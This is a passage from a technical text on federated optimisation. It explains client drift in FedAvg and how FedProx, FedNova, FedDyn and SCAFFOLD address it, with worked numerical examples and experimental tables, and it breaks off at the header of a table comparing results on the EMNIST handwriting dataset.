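In practice, FedAvg often works better than these bounds suggest. Wang and colleagues, in their field guide to federated optimisation, call its results surprisingly good and note that nobody has a full theoretical explanation. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue that the gap comes from the usual measure of heterogeneity, gradient dissimilarity. It adds up the sizes of the differences between clients, but the server averages their updates, so differences in opposite directions can cancel.

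They illustrate this with linear regression. Every client's labels follow the same true model plus random noise, while the inputs vary from client to client. Each client has only a few examples, so the noise moves its minimum away from the true model. Increasing the noise can make the gradient dissimilarity arbitrarily large. But the errors are independent of one another and of the clients' curvatures, so they average out as the number of clients grows, and FedAvg converges to the true model. More local steps speed up convergence if the step size is small enough.

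Wang, Das and colleagues therefore propose measuring the average drift at optimum, written ρ. Every client starts at the minimum of f and takes K exact local steps, and ρ is the length of the averaged update divided by η_l K. If the client movements cancel, ρ is zero. In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, five steps move the average by 0.090, which gives ρ = 0.18. In the regression problem with M clients holding n examples each, ρ is of the order of 1/√(nM), while a single client's typical disagreement is of the order of 1/√n.

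They measured ρ on two tasks in which each client holds one person's data: recognising handwritten characters, and predicting the next word in posts on the programming site Stack Overflow. The exact optimum of a neural network is unknown, so they used a model trained with ordinary minibatch SGD in its place. As the number of local steps K grew, ρ² stayed close to zero on both tasks, while the quantity that earlier proofs use to bound it rose slowly. When they measured the same two quantities at rounds 50 and 100 of FedAvg training on the handwriting data, the bound was about ten times the actual value. Both levelled off as K increased, whereas the standard proofs assume growth with K².

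This is good evidence that drift is mild when a very large number of people each contribute a little data of the same general kind. It applies less well to a handful of hospitals, because with five clients there is little cancellation, and systematic differences in equipment or patients may not cancel however many clients join. Wang, Das and colleagues accept that FedAvg performs worse on artificially divided data. They suggest training personalised models if ρ is very large, instead of looking for a more sophisticated way to train one shared model.

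Patel, Glasgow and colleagues object that ρ cannot explain FedAvg's success in general. Whenever the clients share a minimum, ρ is zero, but the two clients whose losses each depend on only one parameter still make slow progress. The two papers are consistent because Wang, Das and colleagues assume that every client's loss is strongly convex, which rules out a loss that ignores one parameter. Which assumption is closer to practice depends on the data. A client with no examples of a class learns little about the parameters that matter only for that class, so an extreme label split may resemble the slow case.

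The main alternative to FedAvg in this debate is minibatch SGD, which resembles FedSGD except that each client averages K minibatch gradients at the shared model. This avoids drift, but even with perfect gradients the worst-case error falls only in proportion to 1/R, however large K is. With local steps, that part of the error can in principle fall in proportion to 1/(KR) if the clients are similar enough.

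Early proofs of an advantage from local steps assumed that client gradients stay close to the shared gradient at every x. For quadratic losses, this forces all clients to have the same Hessian, which excludes the interesting cases. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues showed that assuming small client gradients at the optimum isn't enough either, and conjectured that similar curvature was the missing condition. Patel, Stich and colleagues proved this for convex losses. Their proof only has to bound the disagreement between gradients at points the averaged model visits, and they give nearly matching lower bounds.

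Up to constants, their conditions require the clients' curvatures to differ by less than L/√R, and the client gradients at the optimum to be smaller than L/√R times the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Minibatch noise must not be too large either. With R = 100 rounds, the curvatures may differ by about a tenth of L, and with 10,000 rounds by about a hundredth. Local steps are therefore most useful early on, when the model is far from the optimum and a small bias hardly matters. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues suggest starting with local steps, then either reducing the client step size or switching to minibatch SGD near the end.

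All these proofs assume convex losses. For neural networks, the direct measurements of ρ are more informative than the bounds, but they cover only a few datasets and small models.

### What an operator can observe

The most practical sign of client drift is how the number of rounds needed to reach a target changes as K, the number of local steps, increases. When drift is weak, more local steps reduce the number of rounds, with diminishing returns. When drift is strong, the number of rounds rises again, or the model never reaches the target. In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, FedAvg comes within 0.1 of the optimum in six rounds with one local step and in four with two, but never does so with five. McMahan and colleagues saw such a rise in some settings of their digits experiment with two digits per client. The operator should retune the client step size for each K, because a step size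 that suits K = 1 may be too large for K = 50.

Disagreement between client updates is a second sign of drift. Theoretical analyses measure it with the consensus error, which is the average squared distance between the clients' models and their mean. It is also useful to compare the length of the average update with the typical length of a single client's update. Once the example has settled with K = 5, the clients still move by 0.288 each round, but in opposite directions, so the average doesn't move. An operator who uses secure aggregation can still make this comparison if each client includes the squared length of its update in what it sends, because the server needs only the sum.

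Disagreement between clients doesn't prove bias on its own, because their updates also point in opposite directions at the true optimum. If the clients' losses have equal curvature, this disagreement can be large yet harmless. Low disagreement is more informative, because drift can't do much harm when the clients barely move apart.

A third sign is that the loss on a single client's data falls during local training and jumps back up when the client receives the averaged model. In the settled example with K = 5, the first client reduces its loss from 0.247 to 0.086 in every round, then starts the next at 0.247 again. However, such a jump would also occur at the exact minimum of f if no single model suited every client. The operator should measure the loss on data that the client did not train on, since part of the fall may otherwise be overfitting. Results for each client are worth recording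 in any case. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2025) points out that a FedAvg model can have reasonable average accuracy and still do badly on individual clients.

A more direct test is to set K to 1 for some rounds once the loss has levelled off, with as many clients per round as possible. If the loss on the combined data then falls further, taking multiple local steps was probably keeping it higher. It's best to keep η_l unchanged at first, because a smaller step size also reduces minibatch noise and could lower the loss for that reason alone.

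Another option is to train to the end twice, with different client step sizes. Mangold and colleagues use this to correct the bias as well as to detect it. For small steps the bias is nearly proportional to η_l, so when one step size is twice the other, doubling the result from the smaller and subtracting the result from the larger cancels most of the bias. With K = 10 in the example, step sizes of 0.01 and 0.005 lead to 0.8076 and 0.8206. Twice the second minus the first is 0.8337, close to the optimum of 0.8333. The method, called Richardson-Romberg extrapolation, also reduces the bias from minibatch noise and needs no stored information on the clients, but it requires a second training run. The proof covers strongly convex losses. With neural networks it is safer to compare only the two losses, because parameters from separate runs may not combine into a useful model.

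## Limiting and rescaling unequal local work with FedProx and FedNova

In the drift examples so far, every client took the same number of local steps, but real clients rarely do. When all clients train for the same number of epochs, those with more data take more steps. When the server ends each round at a deadline, a new phone will have completed more steps than an old one. Clients that miss the deadline are called stragglers, and the server can wait for them, drop them or average in whatever work they have finished. Waiting makes every client wait for the slowest one. Dropping stragglers wastes their work, and it biases the model if the slow phones belong mostly to one group of users.

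FedProx and FedNova both let the server use updates from clients that haven't finished their local training. FedProx changes the loss that each client trains on, so that clients stay closer to the shared model, while FedNova changes how the server averages the updates. Neither requires clients to store anything between rounds, so both suit phones as well as hospitals.

### FedProx's penalty on distance

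Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed that client i should approximately minimise

h_i(y) = f_i(y) + (μ/2)‖y − x‖²,

where x is the shared model it received and y is its local model. The second part is the proximal term, and μ sets its strength. Its gradient is μ(y − x), so a local step becomes

y ← y − η_l [g + μ(y − x)].

The extra pull is zero at the start of the round and grows in proportion to the distance from x. With μ = 0, the step is the same as in FedAvg. The client needs memory for a second copy of the model while it trains, but it sends nothing extra, and the server averages as before.

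These are the results of ten local steps of size 0.1 in the example with curvatures 1 and 5, where the optimum is 0.833. The fourth column shows the share of the distance to the end point that remains after each round.

| μ | Settles at | Distance from the optimum | Error left after each round | Rounds from x = 0 to within 0.01 of the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 0.605 | 0.228 | 17.5% | 3 |
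| 1 | 0.651 | 0.182 | 36% | 5 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 67% | 11 |

A penalty of μ = 5 removes almost two thirds of the bias but nearly quadruples the number of rounds. Taking fewer local steps works better here. FedAvg with two steps per round settles at 0.798 in seven rounds, so it gets closer to the optimum than FedProx with μ = 5, and in fewer rounds.

The server can recover much of the lost speed by enlarging the average update. If it doubles the update in the μ = 5 case, training settles at the same 0.750 in four rounds instead of 11. *Tighter Performance Theory of FedExProx* (2024) proves that this combination of a proximal term and an enlarged server step can outperform ordinary gradient descent on some classes of loss.

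Some bias remains even if every client minimises h_i exactly. *FedSplit* (Pathak and Wainwright, 2020) shows that exact FedProx minimises the average of the clients' Moreau envelopes instead of the average of their losses. The Moreau envelope of f_i at x is the lowest value of h_i when the shared model is x. It is a smoothed copy of f_i with the same minimum but less curvature. For a quadratic loss of curvature a, the envelope has curvature aμ/(a + μ). With μ = 5, the example's curvatures of 1 and 5 become 0.83 and 2.5, which puts the minimum of the average at 0.75. As μ grows, their ratio returns towards 5 and the end point moves towards 0.833. The bias disappears at any μ if the clients share a minimum, but Pathak and Wainwright remark that such clients would have little reason to train together.

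Missing the minimum of f does not always make the model worse, because that minimum is only an estimate from limited data. In a simulation with 25 clients holding 500 examples each, *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) found that FedProx and multi-step FedAvg both achieved a low estimation error, even though neither reached a stationary point of the pooled loss.

### Inexact solutions and FedProx's convergence theorem

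A client with a deadline cannot minimise h_i exactly. Li and colleagues measure how far it got with a number γ between 0 and 1. A local model y is a γ-inexact solution if

‖∇h_i(y)‖ ≤ γ‖∇h_i(x)‖.

The client starts at y = x, so it meets γ = 1 without taking a step, while γ = 0 requires an exact minimum. In the example with μ = 1, each step multiplies the shallow client's remaining gradient by 0.8, so γ is 0.11 after ten steps but 0.51 for a straggler that stops after three. Each client can have a different γ in each round, and the theorem then uses the largest.

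The theorem covers non-convex losses whose gradients are L-smooth, meaning that they change by at most L times the distance moved, and whose curvature never falls below −L₋. It also assumes that the gradient dissimilarity bound holds with G = 0, so that the mean squared size of the client gradients is at most B²‖∇f(x)‖². If S clients take part and μ̄ = μ − L₋ is positive, the expected value of f falls by at least ρ‖∇f(x)‖² in the round, where

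ρ = 1/μ − γB/μ − √2·B(1 + γ)/(μ̄√S) − LB(1 + γ)/(μ̄μ) − LB²(1 + γ)²/(2μ̄²) − LB²(1 + γ)²(2√(2S) + 2)/(μ̄²S).

The guarantee applies only when ρ is positive. The first term is the progress the round would make without the losses that the other five subtract. The second term accounts for unfinished local work, the third and sixth for sampling only some clients, and the fourth and fifth for the distance that clients move from x. The last three terms shrink faster than the first as μ grows, but the second and third do not. For ρ to be positive, γB must be below 1 and B must be below √S. With the ten clients per round that Li and colleagues used in their experiments, B must be below about 3.2.

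Setting G to zero is hard to justify late in training, because the client gradients usually still differ at the minimum of f, and no finite B can cover that difference. Li and colleagues therefore require the bound only where the gradient of f is larger than a chosen threshold. In the example, FedProx with μ = 5 settles at 0.750, where the client gradients are 0.75 and −1.25 and the gradient of f is −0.25, so B is about 4.1. Even if every client takes part and solves its local problem exactly, the theorem guarantees further progress from there only for μ above 63.

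For convex losses and exact solutions, Li and colleagues suggest μ ≈ 6LB², which gives ρ ≈ 1/(24LB²). Ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 1/L guarantees a decrease of at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which is 12B² times the decrease guaranteed for FedProx. They acknowledge that their analysis does not show FedProx to be faster than distributed SGD without local steps. The conditions in the analysis are sufficient but not necessary for convergence, and their experiments used much smaller penalties than such formulas tend to give.

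### How much of FedProx's gain came from the penalty

Li and colleagues tested FedProx on one synthetic dataset and four real ones: handwritten digits on 1,000 devices with two digits each, handwritten letters on 200 devices, lines from 143 speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays, and tweets from 772 accounts. Each round used ten devices, with a full workload of 20 local epochs. To simulate stragglers, they gave 0%, 50% or 90% of the selected devices a random number of epochs below 20. FedAvg dropped these devices, while FedProx included their partial work in the average.

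With 90% stragglers, FedProx's test accuracy was on average 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's. FedProx differed from FedAvg in two ways: it included the stragglers' partial work, which FedAvg dropped, and it added a tuned penalty. A version that kept the partial work but set μ to zero still had faster and steadier loss curves than FedAvg, and a positive μ steadied them further. Li and colleagues plot these differences but do not report how many of the 22 points came from each change.

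Without stragglers, FedProx with μ = 0 is the same as FedAvg, so runs without stragglers show the effect of the penalty alone. A positive μ made some diverging runs converge in this setting. Across the experiments, it raised accuracy in most cases. The benefit of keeping partial work depends on the data. On an IID synthetic dataset, dropping stragglers did little harm, presumably because the remaining devices held the same kind of data.

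Two choices in the set-up favour the penalty. Li and colleagues ran each dataset with μ at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and reported results for the best value, which was 1 on three datasets, 0.01 on one and 0.001 on another. They describe an 80/20 split into training and test data but no separate validation set, so the reported accuracies may be somewhat optimistic. They also tuned the client step size on FedAvg with one local epoch, then used the same step size for 20 epochs. A step size that suits one epoch can be too large for 20, and a smaller one might have steadied FedAvg without any penalty.

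The FedProx paper also tests adjusting μ during training, raising it by 0.1 whenever the loss rises and lowering it by 0.1 after five consecutive falls. Even from deliberately bad starting values (1 on IID data, 0 on non-IID data), this rule gave competitive results on the synthetic datasets. The operator doesn't need a separate run for each value of μ, but the server needs a reliable measure of the loss in every round.

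### Why unequal work changes the objective

Keeping partial work can mean that clients take different numbers of local steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that FedAvg then converges to the minimum of a wrongly weighted sum of the clients' losses. They call this objective inconsistency.

It follows from a short calculation. If the step size is small, client i's gradient barely changes during the round, so its K_i steps move it by about −η_l K_i ∇f_i(x). The server's average update is then

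−η_l Σ p_i K_i ∇f_i(x).

Training stops where this sum is zero, which is a stationary point of Σ w_i f_i(x) with weights

w_i = p_i K_i / Σ_j p_j K_j.

In FedAvg, a client that takes four times as many local steps counts four times as much. Suppose two clients have equal weight, and their losses have curvature 1 and minima at 0 and 1. The first takes 10 local steps per round and the second takes 40. Their effective weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so FedAvg tends to 0.8 as the step size shrinks, although the minimum of the global objective f is at 0.5.

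Objective inconsistency occurs even when the curvatures are equal, unlike the drift bias in the last section. Smaller steps reduced that bias, but they do not remove objective inconsistency.

Training every client for the same number of epochs causes the problem even without stragglers. Then K_i = E n_i / B, where B is the minibatch size, so K_i is proportional to n_i. The intended weight p_i is also proportional to n_i, which makes the effective weight proportional to n_i². A hospital with 9,000 scans should count nine times as much as one with 1,000, but it counts 81 times as much. Giving every hospital the same number of steps avoids this, though the small hospital then goes through its data nine times as often.

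Wang, Liu and colleagues also bound the resulting error. However long training lasts, the squared gradient of f can stay as high as the order of χ²κ², where

χ² = Σ (p_i − w_i)² / w_i

measures how wrong the weights are, and κ² measures how much the clients' gradients disagree. They construct a case that attains this order, so better analysis cannot remove it. In the example, χ² is 0.5625. The client gradients at 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.2, with a mean square of 0.16 under the effective weights. The product is 0.09, exactly the square of f's gradient there, which is 0.3. The error would vanish if the weights were right or the clients' losses were identical.

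It probably matters whether the same phones are always slow. If background tasks slow down phones at random, the weights favour different phones in each round and the effect resembles noise. But if old phones are slow every time, their owners count for less throughout training.

### FedNova's normalised average

FedNova (federated normalised averaging) divides each update by the number of steps behind it before averaging. With plain SGD on the clients, the server computes

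x ← x + K_eff Σ p_i Δ_i / K_i, with K_eff = Σ p_i K_i,

where Δ_i is client i's update. The division gives every client its intended weight, and the factor K_eff, the effective number of steps, restores the overall length of the update. Compared with FedAvg, the server multiplies client i's update by K_eff / K_i. In the example, K_eff is 25, so the factors are 2.5 for the client with 10 steps and 0.625 for the client with 40. If all clients take the same number of steps, every factor is 1 and FedNova is identical to FedAvg.

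When the server samples clients, it calculates the weights and K_eff from those taking part in the round. Clients have to report how many steps they took. Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*, point out that this reveals the size of a client's dataset and how long it trained. Secure aggregation could hide this information, because the server needs only the sums of n_i Δ_i / K_i, n_i K_i and n_i over the clients.

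The correction relies on a client's movement being proportional to its number of steps, which holds only while its gradient stays roughly constant. In the example, how well the correction works depends on the step size.

| Step size | FedAvg settles at | FedNova settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 0.274 |
| 0.01 | 0.776 | 0.464 |
| 0.001 | 0.798 | 0.496 |
| Limit of very small steps | 0.8 | 0.5 |

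With a step size of 0.1, FedNova ends further from the optimum of 0.5 than FedAvg. The second client's 40 steps cover 98.5% of the distance to its minimum, but most of the later ones hardly move it. Dividing its update by 40 therefore gives it too little influence.

FedNova also does not correct drift caused by unequal curvature. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 5, both clients take ten steps, so FedNova settles at 0.605, as FedAvg does.

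The bias from curvature is consistent with FedNova's convergence theorem. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that FedNova reaches a stationary point of f at a rate of 1/√(N K̄ R), where N is the number of clients, K̄ the average number of local steps and R the number of rounds. This holds even if clients change their optimisers and numbers of steps from round to round, but it requires a client step size of √(N/(K̄R)). An operator who plans four times as many rounds therefore has to halve the step size, which also reduces the bias from curvature. Under FedAvg, a smaller step size would not correct the wrong weights.

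### FedProx seen through its weights

The same framework explains what μ does when clients take unequal numbers of steps. In FedProx, each local step first multiplies the distance moved so far by 1 − η_l μ and then adds the new gradient step. The client's update is therefore a sum of its gradients in which older ones count for less. The factors on these gradients add up to

[1 − (1 − η_l μ)^{K_i}] / (η_l μ),

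which is the client's effective number of steps. It equals K_i when μ = 0 and approaches 1/(η_l μ) when K_i is large. With this number in place of K_i in the formula for the weights, the clients with 10 and 40 steps give the following results.

| η_l μ | Effective steps, first client | Effective steps, second client | Weight of the second client | Average effective steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 25 |
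| 0.01 | 9.6 | 33.1 | 0.78 | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

A larger μ brings the weights closer to the intended 0.5, but only by discarding most of the local work. At η_l μ = 0.5, the weights are almost exactly 0.5, but an average of 25 local steps has the effect of two. Wang, Liu and colleagues derive a best value of η_l μ from their bound. This value rises with the number of clients and falls with the number of local steps and, very slowly, with the number of rounds. Its formula includes constants that an operator would not know, so it can guide adjustments to μ but not the choice of a starting value.

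FedNova can keep the penalty without this loss. The server divides each update by its effective number of steps, then multiplies the average by Σ p_i K_i as before. At η_l μ = 0.1, the combined scaling factors for the two updates would be about 3.8 and 2.5. Both are above 1 because they restore the length that the penalty removed, and the larger factor applies to the client that did less work.

### Tests of FedNova

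Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on CIFAR-10. They divided the dataset among 16 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, which gives very unequal label proportions, and trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, for 100 rounds. Each client trained for two epochs per round, which took between 16 and 408 local steps. The clients' datasets therefore differed in size by a factor of about 25, and their effective weights in FedAvg differed by a factor of about 650. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

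| Local epochs | Client optimiser | FedAvg weighting | FedNova weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SGD | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| 2 | SGD with momentum | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| 2 | SGD with a proximal term | 60.4% (FedProx) | 69.9% |
| 2 to 5, redrawn each round | SGD | 64.2% | 73.2% |
| 2 to 5, redrawn each round | SGD with momentum | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| 2 to 5, redrawn each round | SGD with a proximal term | 63.7% (FedProx) | 73.4% |

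FedNova beat FedAvg by 5.6 to 9.7 points in every row, far more than the variation between runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues tuned the step size for FedAvg and reused it for FedNova, so tuning did not favour the new method. FedProx did no better than FedAvg. The gain from 60.4% to 69.9% comes from both the corrected weights and the restored update length, so it does not measure the effect of the weights alone. With SCAFFOLD's correction of local steps added, FedAvg and FedNova both reached 74.7%.

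Later results show a smaller advantage for FedNova over FedAvg. Xiao and colleagues compared the two in five settings with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and used five random seeds. They chose FedAvg's number of local epochs on validation data and gave FedNova the same number. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FedAvg reached 60.2% accuracy and FedNova 63.1%, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 2.2 points. In the other four settings, which included handwriting split by writer and Shakespeare's plays split by role, FedNova led by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

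FedNova improved accuracy more for the worst-served clients than overall. The average accuracy of the worst tenth rose from 30.7% to 34.8% on that CIFAR-10 split and from 68.3% to 71.6% on the handwriting data, though the results varied considerably between seeds. Overall accuracy may have improved less because tuning kept local training to one or two epochs, which left less drift for any method to correct. FedNova adds almost no overhead, so even a small gain can justify using it where clients' workloads differ.

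### Choosing μ and the amount of local work

Recent tests do not support any default value for μ. *FedDuA* (2025) tuned it over the same four values as the original experiments and found no improvement from the penalty. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) tried values from 0.00001 to 5 with two, three and four clients, and reports that values of 1 and above consistently did worse. At μ = 1, accuracy was 74.8% with four clients (the lowest reported, with a spread of 2.8 points) and 79.6% with two (with a spread of 4.3 points), so the ranking of settings is uncertain. In the original experiments, however, 1 was the best value on three of the five datasets. Results can differ because the effect of μ depends on the client step size, the number of local steps and the curvature of the losses.

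Even a tuned μ can give unreliable gains. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) trained models to predict the remaining life of engines. The best of three μ values, 0.1, reduced the typical prediction error from 17.95 to 17.07. This closed about 21% of the gap between training alone and training on pooled data, but the figure ranged from about 6% to 30% across three seeds. Personalised models closed about 70% of the gap. The best μ also depended on the goal, as 0.001 was better than 0.1 at detecting faults in a single run.

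Xiao and colleagues found that FedProx, with μ tuned over five values, was the most accurate method on Shakespeare, at 50.7%. On CIFAR-10, the run with one of the five seeds collapsed and pulled FedProx's average accuracy down to 51.6%. Before adopting a μ, an operator should therefore compare FedProx over several seeds with alternatives, including FedAvg with fewer local steps or a smaller step size.

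Kabgani and Ahookhosh (2026), in *Beyond Conventional Federated Learning via High-Order Regularization*, replace the squared distance in the penalty with a higher power p, which penalises small movements less and large ones more. If gradients stay constant, a client whose gradient is 32 times as large moves 32 times as far under the quadratic penalty, but only twice as far with p = 6. On handwriting from 60 people, all powers from 2 to 8 did about equally well under normal conditions. When 12 of the clients had wrong labels, three times as many local steps and a step size four times as large, p = 6 gave a loss 23% lower than the quadratic penalty. The test changed all three together, so it does not show that the method helps with unequal work alone.

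*FedPBS* (AbouNassar, Elshall and Abdulah, 2026) applies the penalty only to clients with small minibatches, whose updates are less stable. It reports 65.7% on a non-IID split of CIFAR-10, against 61.7% for FedProx. It also adapts each client's minibatch size to the client's resources, which may explain part of the difference.

The operator can also limit each client's distance from the shared model by deciding when the client stops training. In FedStop, proposed by Xiao and colleagues, a client trains for another epoch only if the predicted fall in its loss exceeds a penalty on the extra squared distance from the shared model. FedProx penalises the same distance. Because clients stop at different times, the server uses FedNova's normalised average. On the CIFAR-10 split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the worst tenth of clients reached 39.0% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for FedNova with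 a fixed number of epochs, and overall accuracy was about the same.

Most of that gain seems to come from reducing the number of local epochs over time. The average fell from 3.8 in the first hundred rounds to 2.0 in the last hundred. When Xiao and colleagues shuffled each round's epoch counts among the clients, the results were just as good within the noise. Reducing every client's local work as training proceeds, as McMahan and colleagues suggested for FedAvg, may therefore achieve much of the same gain without each client having to decide how much work to do.

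Keeping client models close together does not always improve accuracy. *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (Sun and Tao, 2026) cites image experiments in which accuracy was lower when clients disagreed less. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (Niakh, 2026) fitted a shared weather index to the losses of 50 solar farms, whose loss functions differ in smoothness. An adaptive server optimiser converged faster and to a lower overall loss than FedAvg or FedProx in that study.

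### FedDyn, a penalty with memory

FedProx's pull towards the shared model is zero at the start of a round, so it cannot keep a client at the optimum of f if the client's own gradient there is not zero. FedDyn adds a stored linear term to the penalty, which each client updates when it takes part. According to Sun and Tao, such a term must equal minus the client's own gradient at the optimum. In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, the client gradients at the optimum are 0.833 and −0.833, so stored terms of −0.833 and 0.833 would cancel them and neither client would move. *Federated Optimization under Averaged Strong Convexity Assumption* (2026) proves that FedDyn with exact local solutions needs the same order of rounds as SCAFFOLD with exact gradients. It is still an open question how to keep that behaviour when clients solve their problems only approximately. FedADMM, which also combines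 a penalty with stored terms, lets clients stop at a fixed tolerance, but *Relative-Error Composite Federated Optimization with One Server-Side Proximal Step per Round* (2026) notes that its guarantee then includes an error that never disappears. Like SCAFFOLD, FedDyn needs clients to keep a vector as large as the model between rounds, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

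## Correcting each local step with SCAFFOLD

SCAFFOLD, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, keeps a correction on each client between rounds, as FedDyn does, but applies it directly to the gradient in every local step. Each client stores an estimate c_i of its own gradient, the server stores an estimate c of the average gradient, and each local step corrects the gradient by the difference between the two. The estimates are called control variates, after a statistical technique that reduces the error of one estimate by subtracting the known error of a related one.

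### The algorithm

All control variates can start at zero. With equally weighted clients, a round has five steps.

1. The server picks S of the N clients at random and sends them the shared model x and its control variate c.
2. Client i copies x into y_i and takes K local steps, y_i ← y_i − η_l (g_i(y_i) − c_i + c), where g_i(y_i) is a minibatch gradient.
3. The client computes a new control variate c_i⁺. Under option I this is g_i(x), the client's gradient at the shared model. Under option II it is c_i − c + (x − y_i)/(K η_l).
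4. The client sends y_i − x and c_i⁺ − c_i to the server, and keeps c_i⁺ until its next turn.
5. The server sets x ← x + (η_g/S) Σ (y_i − x) and c ← c + (1/N) Σ (c_i⁺ − c_i), with both sums over the S clients.

The server divides the sum of the model updates by S but the sum of the control variate updates by N. This keeps c equal to the mean of all N stored control variates, including those of clients that did not take part in the round. Both start at zero. In each round, the sum of the stored c_i changes by Σ (c_i⁺ − c_i), so their mean changes by 1/N of that, which is what the server adds to c. The equality fails if a client stores c_i⁺ but its message never reaches the server, so on unreliable links a client should keep its old control variate until the server confirms receipt.

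Option I needs an extra pass over the client's data, while option II reuses gradients that the client has already computed. Adding up the K local steps gives

x − y_i = η_l [Σ g_i(y_i) − K c_i + K c],

where the sum runs over the models the client passed through. Dividing by K η_l gives the client's average gradient, minus c_i, plus c. Adding c_i − c then leaves only the average gradient over the local steps. This works for plain SGD. A client that uses momentum or an adaptive optimiser would have to average its gradients separately. Karimireddy and colleagues note that option I can be more stable, but they used option II in all their experiments.

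### How the correction stops drift

With unlimited communication, each client would update its current model y_i using the average of all clients' gradients at y_i. SCAFFOLD approximates this average with gradients from earlier rounds. If c_i is close to the client's gradient at y_i, the two nearly cancel in the corrected step, leaving c, the approximate average gradient. The error depends on how much the gradients have changed since the clients last computed them, not on how much the clients differ.

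In the example with curvatures 1 and 5, the client gradients at the optimum of 0.833 are 0.833 and −0.833. Once the client control variates equal these gradients, their mean c is zero. The corrected gradients are then 0.833 − 0.833 + 0 = 0 for the first client and −0.833 + 0.833 + 0 = 0 for the second, so neither client moves away from the optimum, however many local steps it takes.

The clients reach these values within a few rounds. The table shows training from x = 0 with five local steps of size 0.1, option II and a server step size of 1.

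| After round | Shared model | c_1 | c_2 | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0 | −1.938 | −0.969 |
| 2 | 0.739 | 0.572 | −1.592 | −0.510 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.801 | −1.168 | −0.183 |
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.859 | −0.930 | −0.036 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 0.857 | −0.841 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.839 | 0.846 | −0.821 | 0.012 |
| Limit | 0.833 | 0.833 | −0.833 | 0 |

The first round is the same as in FedAvg, because the control variates are still zero. The model overshoots slightly in round 4, because the corrections use the previous round's gradients. From round 6 it stays within 0.01 of the optimum. FedAvg took 13 rounds to get that close with one local step per round, and with five local steps it settled at 0.703.

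### Convergence without similar clients

For strongly convex losses, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD needs a number of rounds of the order of

σ²/(μKSe) + L/μ + N/S,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The symbols are those of the bound for FedAvg, with μ again the smallest curvature. The terms with the gradient dissimilarity constants G and B have gone, so the guarantee holds however much the clients differ.

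The new term, N/S, is the average number of rounds between a client's turns. It is 5 when 20 of 100 clients take part in each round, which is small next to L/μ in most problems, but with millions of phones it can exceed the total number of training rounds. For non-convex losses with exact gradients, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to (N/S)^(2/3), so sampling 10 of 100 clients takes about 4.6 times as many rounds as using all 100.

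This bound does not show that local steps are better than minibatch SGD, which avoids them. With every client present, the two methods have the same bound, and more local steps reduce only the noise term. To prove a further benefit, Karimireddy and colleagues had to assume that the clients' curvatures are similar. For quadratic losses with exact gradients and all clients present, the number of rounds is of the order of

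L/(μK) + δ/μ,

where δ is the Hessian dissimilarity. The first term falls as K rises and the second stays the same. They are equal at K = L/δ, and beyond that point even unlimited local steps could at most halve the total. The distance between the clients' minima does not appear in it.

In the example, L/δ is 5/2 = 2.5. With a step size of 0.1, each round eventually leaves 70% of the error when K = 1, 43% when K = 2 and 40% when K = 3. With ten local steps the figure is still 40%, and it then rises to 71% with 20 and 88% with 50. Training slows because of how option II updates the correction. When every client takes part and the server step size is 1, the correction c − c_i changes in each round by

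(y_i − x_new)/(K η_l),

where x_new is the new shared model. Once the clients have nearly reached the minima of their corrected losses, extra steps barely change y_i but still increase the divisor, so the control variates learn more slowly. The model still reaches the right point, unlike in FedAvg.

*SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (Tovmasvan, Hanzely and colleagues, 2026) extends the quadratic result to other convex losses. With exact gradients and every client present, the gap after R rounds is at most of the order of (L/K + δ)D²/R, where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Earlier proofs limited how far clients could move from the shared model, which kept K η_l below the order of 1/L. The new proof allows clients to move far as long as they stay close to one another, so K η_l can be as large as the order of 1/δ. Tovmasvan and colleagues also prove that no constant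 step size gives a better rate for this version of the algorithm, which uses option I with a minibatch gradient and so doubles the number of gradients per round.

The result is weaker when only some clients take part. If absent clients keep their old control variates, additional local steps may not bring the full reduction in communication rounds, even when all clients have identical losses.

Another recent proof, in *Federated Optimization under Averaged Strong Convexity Assumption*, requires only the average loss f to be strongly convex, rather than every client's loss. A hospital with fewer patients than its model has parameters cannot have a strongly convex loss, because some changes to the parameters leave the loss the same. Under the weaker assumption, and with exact gradients, SCAFFOLD's error still shrinks by at least a constant factor per round on average, even when the server samples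 clients.

### The EMNIST comparison

Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They divided the data among 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round, and each local epoch consisted of five steps. The model was logistic regression, which has a convex loss. The hardest split sorted the data fully by label, while a milder one gave each client 10% random and 90% sorted data. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach 50% test accuracy.

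| Method | Local epochs | Fully sorted | 10% random | IID |
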